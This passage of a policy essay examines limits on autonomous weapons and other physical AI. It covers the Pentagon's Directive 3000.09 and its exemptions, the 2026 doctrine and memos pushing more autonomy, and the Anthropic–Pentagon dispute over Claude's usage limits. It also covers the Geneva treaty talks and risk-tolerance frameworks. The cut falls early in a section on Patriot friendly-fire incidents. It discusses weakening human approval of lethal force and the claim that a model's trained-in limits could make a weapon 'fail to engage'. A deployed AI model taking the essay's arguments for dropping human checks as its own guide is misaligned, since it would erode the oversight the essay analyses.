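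Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the further example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. The Altius is capable of more autonomy than its users allow, like a Phalanx gun set to recommend firing and wait for an operator.

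Outsiders can find it hard to tell which setting a crew used. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked retreating fighters without a link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person is supposed to carry out every strike. The drone's wreckage would probably not show whether an operator was involved.

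The definition of a "specific target group" is also hard to apply. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the group, it isn't clear whether the commander or the software has selected the targets.

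Software that recommends targets raises a related problem. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) mentions Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army reportedly used to help identify targets in Gaza, and warns against confusing such tools with autonomous weapons. If an officer picks a name from a computer's list and a guided bomb then strikes that person, the bomb is semi-autonomous under the American definitions, however little thought the officer gave to the choice. The directive regulates the weapon, but much of the targeting decision may be made before the weapon is loaded.

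### Human judgment and the senior review

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

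A commander can exercise judgment over an attack without approving each target. Suppose a commander knows that an area of desert contains enemy tanks and no civilians, and launches a drone that will attack any tank it finds there for the next hour. The commander has exercised judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target. The drone then selects and destroys a tank without human involvement. The directive could permit this, since it sets no maximum level of autonomy and doesn't ban even weapons that choose human targets. It mostly determines who must agree before the armed forces may develop and field such weapons.

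In the senior review, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Two take part both times: the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. The third is the under secretary responsible for research before development, and the under secretary responsible for buying and maintaining weapons before fielding.

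The reviewers check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have examined it. They also check that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

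The review accounts for severity by requiring a standard of testing that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon that could sink a ferry therefore needs better evidence than one that could wreck an empty truck. In this respect the review resembles the FDA's premarket approval.

Approval also applies only to specific operating conditions. A new version of a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. A drone approved to hunt tanks in a desert would need another review before it could be used in a city. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need. Such needs are common in war, and the directive sets no time limit on waivers.

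### Why defensive guns get more freedom

Many weapons don't need review by the three senior officials because the directive exempts four kinds of use. These weapons still need the ordinary approvals for buying and using weapons. The first four rows of the table give examples of exempt uses, and the last two rows are not exempt.

| Weapon and use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot selected | No |
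| A ship's gun that selects and shoots down incoming missiles while its crew supervises | No |
| A similar supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat on operations | No |
| A jammer that selects and disrupts enemy radars without physical force | No |
| A gun that selects and shoots people who approach a base on foot | Yes |
| A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them | Yes |

The ship's gun and the valley drone both select their targets and can kill. A limit based only on severity of harm would not easily distinguish them, particularly after the Phalanx accident of 1989.

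Speed is the obvious explanation. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in under 30 seconds. A rocket fired at a tank from 150 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in half a second, so an interceptor that waited for the crew's consent would be useless. The exemption therefore covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning those that are too fast or too numerous.

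But if speed were the only condition, the exemption would also cover a drone that hunts mobile missile launchers, which may fire and hide within minutes. The exemption also requires that an operator supervise the weapon, that the weapon defend a particular place or vehicle, and that its targets be "materiel", which means equipment and not people. Equipment can have people inside it, like the friendly aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003. However, most of what flies straight at a warship during an attack has nobody on board.

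A calculation with invented figures shows why these conditions matter. The earlier inequality used one loss for both a mistaken act and a delayed one, but for a warship the losses differ, since delay kills the crew and a mistake kills somebody else. Suppose that a missile would kill 20 sailors if it hit, and that waiting for consent would let through one missile in ten that the ship's automatic defences would otherwise have stopped. During an attack, waiting costs

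0.1 × 20 = 2 lives per missile.

If an operator's check also prevented one mistake per hundred missiles, and each mistake would have killed one person, the check would save only 0.01 lives per missile, so the crew should switch to automatic.

On an ordinary day near a busy airport, almost nothing on the radar is a missile. Suppose that one contact in 10,000 is a missile, and that one in 100,000 is an airliner carrying 150 people that the automatic defences would mistake for a missile, an error an operator would notice. For each contact, waiting for the operator's approval then loses 2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0002 lives on average and saves 150 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0015. Requiring approval saves more than seven times as many lives as it loses, although the ship, the weapon and the worst credible harm are the same as before.

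So the exemption looks most like a limit based on risk, where urgency counts as part of the risk and the operating conditions are narrow enough to keep mistakes rare. A crew defending its own ship can see roughly what is around it and choose when to switch the gun to automatic, while a drone that has flown 50 kilometres into a valley has no crew nearby to notice a civilian vehicle such as a school bus.

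Risk to life doesn't fully explain these limits. If a supervised gun defends an uncrewed boat, a delay in firing endangers only the boat, which seems a weak reason to accept the same chance of killing a fisherman as when defending a crewed ship. Military custom is probably part of the explanation. Navies have used automatic guns since 1980, and extending permission from crewed ships to the uncrewed vessels that now sail beside them may have seemed a small step.

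### Pressure on the directive in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It has not published the document, but Bloomberg reporters read it and quoted parts in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast-moving warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

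The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight, acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts can both be true because the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

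On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

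The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available, and it's unclear what the Pentagon has changed or means to change. The only hint in the memorandum is its requirement that AI systems be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Supervision would satisfy that definition, even without approval of each attack.

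A surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases has added to the pressure. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes Hegseth's promise that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

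The delay is mostly the months of paperwork before a unit may use a weapon, not the seconds before the weapon fires. The department says the memo doesn't change the rules on operational use. Hegseth has a point, because a base without a working defence is also in danger, and a safety reviewer who never has to account for that danger will be too cautious.

However, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of drone defence. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy of the memo, dated 5 November, had officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official who approves a weapon doesn't seem to need a comparable note on the risk of action, so someone handling many requests would soon notice that approving them makes less work.

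Hegseth also announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a timetable under which the Pentagon would propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and the command would begin work by 1 October. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

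The command's mission is to build and use uncrewed systems quickly. Nothing published so far gives it the power to set autonomy thresholds, and the senior review remains with other officials. But it would be a large organisation, with careers and budgets that depend on autonomous weapons, inside the sector that sets the limits on those weapons.

None of these measures by itself permits a weapon to attack without a person's consent. They change what officials have to justify and on what grounds. The FAA let twin-engined airliners fly further from an airport after years of data showed that their engines rarely failed. The targeting doctrine, in the passages Bloomberg quotes, instead bases the need for complete autonomy on the speed of war and the progress of rivals. Those reasons for wanting autonomy would be just as strong if the weapons made many mistakes.

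Military norms can therefore change quickly without much new evidence about safety, and largely through documents that the department or the president can issue alone. It will be hard to judge how far the limits themselves have changed until a revised directive is published.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set its own limits on the Pentagon's use of the model. It had let the Pentagon use Claude under a special policy, but from September 2025 the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to the court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

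Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from an appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, which led to Claude's removal.

Anthropic's main argument against fully autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough for them. It also argues that humans should make the final decision to use force. A limit based on reliability could loosen as the evidence improves.

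Arguing the government's case, Todd Blanche, the attorney general, wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also worried that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. The Pentagon has said, however, that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was thus more about whether a company may rule out a weapon than about any plan to build one with Claude.

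This dispute is close to the disagreement between sector-based limits and limits from outside. The Pentagon has a good argument that a company's contract terms are a poor way to regulate warfare. Nobody elected Anthropic, it could change its terms next year, and another supplier may set no such limits. But "all lawful uses" leaves the department to police itself on most of what matters here, since Directive 3000.09 is its own policy and it can rewrite the directive or waive the required senior review.

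Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and related bans on doing business with the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She wrote that the administrative record behind the government's actions "is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

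The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. He reasoned that Anthropic had shown it could enforce contract terms through how it trained the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

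Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful. Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Based on three earlier reversals, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will know that they can lose their military business by insisting on such a limit. They face a similar risk under the presidential memorandum of June, which directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on.

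### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Only a treaty could set a limit that binds every armed force, and governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, though the general law of war applies to them.

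On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus. The report sets out "elements for an instrument" but does not settle whether the instrument should be legally binding. A draft the group discussed in 2025 combined a ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully with limits on the rest, such as on their targets, area and duration, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase is as open to interpretation as the American phrase, which may be why so many governments could accept it.

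The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter and clearer rules for autonomous weapons. According to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, it asked governments to ban those whose effects users can't predict and those designed or used to target people directly. For all others, it proposed fixing the operating conditions by limiting the types of target, the area and the time the weapon stays active, and by requiring an effective way to switch it off.

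The ban on targeting people does not follow from the severity of harm. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank may kill four soldiers, and one that shoots a sentry kills one, but only the second would be illegal under the proposal. One reason given for the ban is dignity, on the view that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Another is that errors are more likely when the target is a person. A tank looks much the same from one minute to the next, but the Red Cross points out that a fighter can surrender within seconds, perhaps with a gesture that makes sense only in context. A weapon that recognises soldiers perfectly could still shoot one who had just surrendered and was no longer a lawful target.

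The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

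The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, arguing that the existing law of war is enough. Their position is sector-based, since the law of war is the armed forces' own body of norms. It has some force, because that law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But the law was written for people who make decisions, and it doesn't specify how much of the deciding a commander may hand over. On the opening day, Russia's delegates also objected to the agenda and asked to confine statements by the European Union and other observers to one session at the end of the week. Such disputes led to the cancellation of some formal meetings.

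Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single state can block them. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement issued by Human Rights Watch and other campaigners before the conference, complained of states "weaponizing" this rule and asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Early on 21 November the delegates settled on a weaker compromise. The expert group will write an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal force, so it could still become a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General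 Assembly committee had supported negotiations the month before.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty wouldn't need American or Russian consent, but it wouldn't bind either country without it. Neither has joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

### A risk matrix for weapons

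If governments do write an instrument, they will need a way to decide which weapons to restrict. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Alexander Blanchard, Claudio Novelli and colleagues propose a risk matrix. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that assesses the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people's responses change the danger. A weapon's place in the matrix depends on how likely and how severe its possible harms are, and thresholds of tolerance determine how strictly to regulate it.

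A risk matrix accounts fairly well for the same weapon being more dangerous in some places than in others. A drone that hunts radars exposes far more civilians over a city than over open sea, so the two uses could fall in different cells. The matrix has the same weaknesses as other matrices, including sharp jumps at the boundaries between bands. The likelihood of a mistake in combat is also harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve, because the enemy is trying to cause mistakes.

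Because the matrix cannot determine how much risk is too much, Blanchard and colleagues turn to "community risk appetite", the amount of risk a community is willing to accept. They want a forum with a wide range of stakeholders to settle it by deliberation. The proposal therefore uses both severity, which helps to place a weapon in the matrix, and community norms, which determine what to do about it.

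It is hard to say which community's appetite for risk should count, and the researchers recognise that defining one community for the whole world is a serious obstacle. A country under invasion might accept a drone that hits the wrong vehicle once in 500 attacks if the alternative is losing a city. People who live near the front on the other side would carry much of that risk and get none of the benefit. If the community is the army that uses the drone, its appetite for risk is a sector norm. If it includes everyone the drone might hit, somebody in the forum has to represent the people near the front, whose own government may be on the other side of the war or have no seat.

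## Should equal harm mean equal limits in every sector?

Advocates of severity-based limits think it is unfair to limit a machine that could kill one person less strictly in one sector than in another. Defenders of sector norms reply that the circumstances of a death differ between sectors, even if the harm is equal.

To compare the circumstances, suppose each machine wrongly kills one person. A reaction vessel bursts and kills a technician, a defibrillator sets off a lethal rhythm in its patient, and an automatic gun hits someone on a nearby ship.

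| | Laboratory robot heating a reaction overnight | Implanted defibrillator | Ship's gun in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Staff and anyone else in the building | The patient | People on nearby ships and aircraft |
| Did they consent? | Staff accepted the job and can refuse unsafe work; visitors did not | Usually, before the implant | Sailors accepted the dangers of service; civilians did not |
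| Time to decide | Usually hours | Seconds, or at most about a minute | Often under 30 seconds |
| Who may stop the machine | A supervisor, if one is awake and watching | Nobody at the moment of the shock | The gun crew |
| Autonomy allowed | No human role during the run, if the employer permits it | No human role, within the doctor's settings | Human supervision |

Time explains less of the difference than one might expect. The gun crew has very little time but must still be ready to stop the gun, while the laboratory has all night and may leave its robot unattended. For the defibrillator, every consideration favours autonomy, because the patient agreed to the device, benefits from it and can't wait. The gun is a mixed case because its crew can't wait either, but a mistake would kill people who don't benefit from it and may never have agreed to the danger.

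The laboratory's permission for the robot to run reactions overnight is the hardest to explain, because the reaction could wait until morning and the technician gains little from it beyond her wages. The best explanation is that the robot decides almost nothing and works in an empty room. If the robot starts choosing its own experiments, or a cleaner comes in at night, the laboratory is allowing more autonomy than the circumstances justify.

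### The yearly risks that regulators tolerate

Regulators of older technologies have put numbers on differences like these. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. Someone who worked at that limit for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for society's benefit. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

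The tenfold gap between the limits for workers and the public depends on how a person comes to be in danger, not on the industry. A builder and a chemical worker have the same limit, and people who live near their sites have a stricter one. This supports the argument from consent, but it doesn't support letting each sector choose its own limit.

HSE concedes that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, compared with one in 389,000 in services. Both rates were far below the limit, although the rate in construction was 18 times as high. Most of the protection came from good practice in each industry and from the legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A common limit for physical AI might also rarely be reached, and most of the protection would then still have to come from the sectors.

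Much of the gap between one in a thousand and aviation's target of one in a billion comes from the units. Aviation's figure is per flight-hour and applies separately to each kind of failure that would prevent a safe landing. The regulators who chose it assumed that an airliner had about a hundred such possible failures, which makes one in ten million flight-hours for all of them together. At that rate, a passenger who flies 20 hours a year would have a yearly risk of death of two in a million. A pilot who flies 800 hours would have a risk of 1 in 12,500, slightly higher than the 1 in 14,564 that HSE gives for British mining and quarrying. The comparison is rough, because it assumes that aircraft only just meet the target and that every such failure kills everyone on board, and it leaves out pilots' mistakes and bad weather.

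Comparisons between other industries have similar problems. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a thousandth of a life per year for dam failures in Canada and a millionth for American nuclear facilities. But some of the criteria apply to one person and others to a whole population, so the thousandfold difference may mean very little. The Dutch figures, which are easier to interpret, allow existing facilities ten times the risk of new ones, presumably because changing a design is cheaper than changing a finished plant. A regulator could defend a similar gap in allowed risk between a robot a hospital already owns and one it is about to order.

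### Risks that people choose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk the public accepts. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also thought that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. If Starr was right about voluntary risks, consent could justify very different limits for different machines, since a limit that suited willing patients would be 1,000 times too lenient for civilians near a gun.

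Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that his results depended too much on his assumptions. Starr's line for involuntary risks had only four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best-fitting line showed involuntary risk rising with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8.

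Those two lines can't stay a constant distance apart. Each time the benefit doubles, the ratio of accepted voluntary risk to accepted involuntary risk falls by a factor of

2⁶ ÷ 2¹·⁸ ≈ 18.

The lines cross at some level of benefit, and past that point people would seem to accept more risk when somebody else imposes it than when they choose it. That is hard to believe, and Otway and Cohen thought there was too little data to fit any such curve, so they didn't present it as a finding. For example, Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but another reasonable method gave at most about $100.

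In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues raised a more basic objection to Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies. In half of the judgements, participants thought the activity should be safer. People may live with a danger because they can't do anything about it, so a sector can't treat the absence of protest as consent. However, when the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants considered acceptable, they found that people did tolerate somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities.

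That last result may not be reliable. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans and found no significant link between an activity's benefit and its acceptable risk. The participants ranked the 30 activities by danger in nearly the same order as in 1978. Involuntary and uncontrollable risks were more closely associated with dread than in 1978, and dread was the factor that best explained which activities seemed dangerous.

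Some answers are hard to reconcile with any simple rule. The participants considered smoking and skiing about equally voluntary, and smoking about twice as risky. Yet on average they wanted skiing to be between 7 and 12 times as safe, and smoking to stay roughly as it was. They also agreed only weakly about how much any of the risks should change. Both samples were small, and neither study asked about AI. The findings suggest that people care whether they chose a risk, but a regulator couldn't use them to calculate how much the limits for patients and bystanders should differ.

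### The cost of unequal protection

Unequal limits can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human check costs two dollars in both a hospital and a laboratory. It prevents one death per 100,000 checks in the hospital and one per 10 million in the laboratory. Preventing a death therefore costs $200,000 in the hospital and $20 million in the laboratory. If custom requires the check only in the laboratory, moving $20 million of spending on checks to the hospital would result in one more death in the laboratory and 100 fewer in the hospital.

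In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues looked for differences like this across American life by collecting published cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
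|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing fatal injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

The median cost per year of life saved is nearly 150 times higher for controlling toxic substances than for medicine. In a second study, which covered 185 measures, Tengs and Graham estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year for the same money by choosing the most cost-effective measures, and Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

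James Broughel, a policy researcher, also compares policies as different as public health insurance expansions and air pollution rules by their cost per life saved. He uses a cut-off above which a policy counts as too expensive. One argument for such a cut-off is that an expensive rule can itself cause deaths, because it leaves people with less money to spend on their own health and safety.

The figure of 60,200 lives is doubtful, however. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the US Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those 90 into effect. Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused, so it must have counted at least 59 rules as at least partly in force when the agency had never put them into effect.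 Cancelling those rules would release no money for vaccinations.

Heinzerling, a law professor, also objects to how the studies counted benefits. They left out damage to nature and illnesses that don't kill. They also reduced the value of future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes protection from carcinogens look like especially poor value, since cancer often develops decades after exposure. Some measures appeared several times, and the cost estimates for one arsenic control ranged from $2.3 million to $51 million per year of life saved.

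Her criticisms undermine the total and the comparison with toxic substances, but they don't show that spending is equally effective in every sector. Medicine would have accounted for more than half of the lives saved in the second study's estimate. If that estimate is even roughly right, much of the waste comes from neglecting cheap treatments and has little to do with strict rules in other fields.

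The argument from waste also faces a moral objection. In the invented example, the technician who dies after the laboratory drops its check is not one of the 100 patients whom the hospital saves. She might reasonably object to her employer putting her in more danger because a hospital has a better use for the money. Her complaint is stronger if the university keeps the $20 million. Using a single figure for the cost of a life gives her no special standing, nor would it give any to a foreign civilian whose death made a navy's operations cheaper.

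The argument from waste doesn't support equal limits either. If a regulator values every death at $10 million, a two-dollar check is worthwhile in the hospital, where it prevents $100 of expected loss, but not in the laboratory, where it prevents $1. Valuing the two lives equally therefore means requiring human approval in the hospital but not in the laboratory. A severity-based limit would require both checks or neither, because the worst credible harm in both places is one death. People who want sectors to value lives equally should want them to use the same method for deciding when a check is worthwhile, even if the resulting limits differ.

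HSE combines that method with protection for individuals. Above the yearly limits, a risk is unacceptable almost regardless of its benefits. Below them, an employer may reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which inspectors of major chemical sites used until HSE withdrew it, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A company had to be willing to spend more than that as the risk to a person approached the limit, perhaps up to ten times as much, or £16.5 million. Inspectors could also ask for more if there was a hospital or many children nearby.

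A scheme like this could at least partly answer the technician's complaint. The university could drop a check that does her very little good, unless she already faces a high risk. The factor of ten was only a suggestion, though, and HSE hadn't settled how quickly it should rise.

### Differences with a reason and differences without one

Consent justifies a looser limit only for the people who gave it. Benefit to the person at risk is a separate reason, and it applies to an unconscious patient who can't consent to a shock. Urgency is a reason to let a machine act before anyone can approve, but not a reason to skip checking its settings beforehand.

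Intention is harder to assess. The officer killed by the Phalanx gun in 1989 was as much the victim of an accident as a patient whose defibrillator fails. But a navy that installs the gun has chosen to use lethal force near people who may gain nothing from it, and an enemy may try to make the gun fire at the wrong target. Both are reasons to demand more care from the navy than from a cardiologist. However, enemy interference affects the probability of a mistake, so a limit based on risk would already include it.

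Other differences come mostly from history. Peter Huber, an American engineer and lawyer, noted in the 1980s that one federal agency regulated the hazards of coal and oil power and another those of nuclear power. Nuclear power has some dangers of its own, but a neighbour's death is equally bad whichever fuel the plant uses. The FDA's single class for surgical robots may be a similar case, since it goes back to a decision about a camera holder.

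Public alarm can also make limits stricter in one sector than in another, sometimes for a good reason. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities for the young. The government normally licensed only much more dangerous work, such as making explosives or running nuclear plants, and HSE acknowledges that the risk of death had been low. Judged strictly by severity, the licences would be an overreaction, but children on an organised trip depend on adults to judge the danger for them, so their consent counts for less than a climber's.

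Lobbying is harder to find in the rules themselves because companies usually present their requests as safety arguments. Who chose the limit is therefore important evidence. Özcan writes in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves. A robot may get a looser limit than an ordinary machine doing the same job simply because the robot's maker wrote the limit.

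### Evidence that a difference is unjustified

The most direct evidence would be two machines that have different limits even though all the reasons for limiting them are the same. Suppose a warehouse and a university rent the same model of robot, whose grip sometimes fails. Both use it to move 80-kilogram loads near trained, paid staff, and neither is in a hurry. If the warehouse requires supervision and the university doesn't, one of them should be able to name a relevant difference, such as a fence or a slower arm. If neither can, at least one of the limits is wrong, though the comparison alone wouldn't show which.

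A sector's behaviour can also show whether its stated reason for a limit is the real one. A hospital might defend an unsupervised delivery robot by saying that patients consent to the risks of treatment. It should then set a stricter limit in public corridors, where visitors have not consented. If the limit is the same everywhere, consent can't be the reason for it. Likewise, a sector that appeals to urgency should tighten its limit when there is time to spare, as a gun crew does when it switches the gun out of automatic mode.

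Experiments can settle some of the factual disputes. A hospital could randomly assign infusion pumps to require a nurse's approval or not, as researchers did with defibrillator settings. Deaths would be too rare to compare, so the hospital would have to count wrong doses and the harm from waiting. If the pumps that needed approval gave as many wrong doses as the others, the wait would not benefit patients. If approval prevented many errors and caused little delay, custom alone would not justify a ward's decision to drop it.

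The history of a limit is weaker evidence, but easier to get. Regulators can check whether a limit changed when the facts behind it did. The American limits on twin-engined airliners changed as engine reliability did, which suggests that reliability was the real reason for them. A sector that loosens its limits while its machines' error rates stay the same is probably responding to something else, such as cost or competition.

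Surveys of the people at risk would help test claims about consent. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants agreed only weakly, so a survey is unlikely to produce a precise limit. But it could show that most technicians didn't know a robot ran reactions overnight in the next room, in which case their employer couldn't claim they had accepted the danger.

Often none of this evidence will exist. It then seems fair to ask whoever wants the looser limit to explain why, particularly if the people at risk never agreed to it and get nothing in return. The American exemption for supervised guns on uncrewed boats would be a good first case to ask about, because a delay in firing endangers no crew.

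## Does a human check reduce severe harm?

Severity-based limits usually require more human control when the possible harm is greater. That helps only if the person notices the machine's mistakes and can stop them in time. Accident inquiries and experiments suggest that people miss many mistakes. How many they miss depends on their training, what other information they have, and perhaps whether they form their own opinion first.

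One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A person may follow a wrong recommendation or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example from 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer.

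### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

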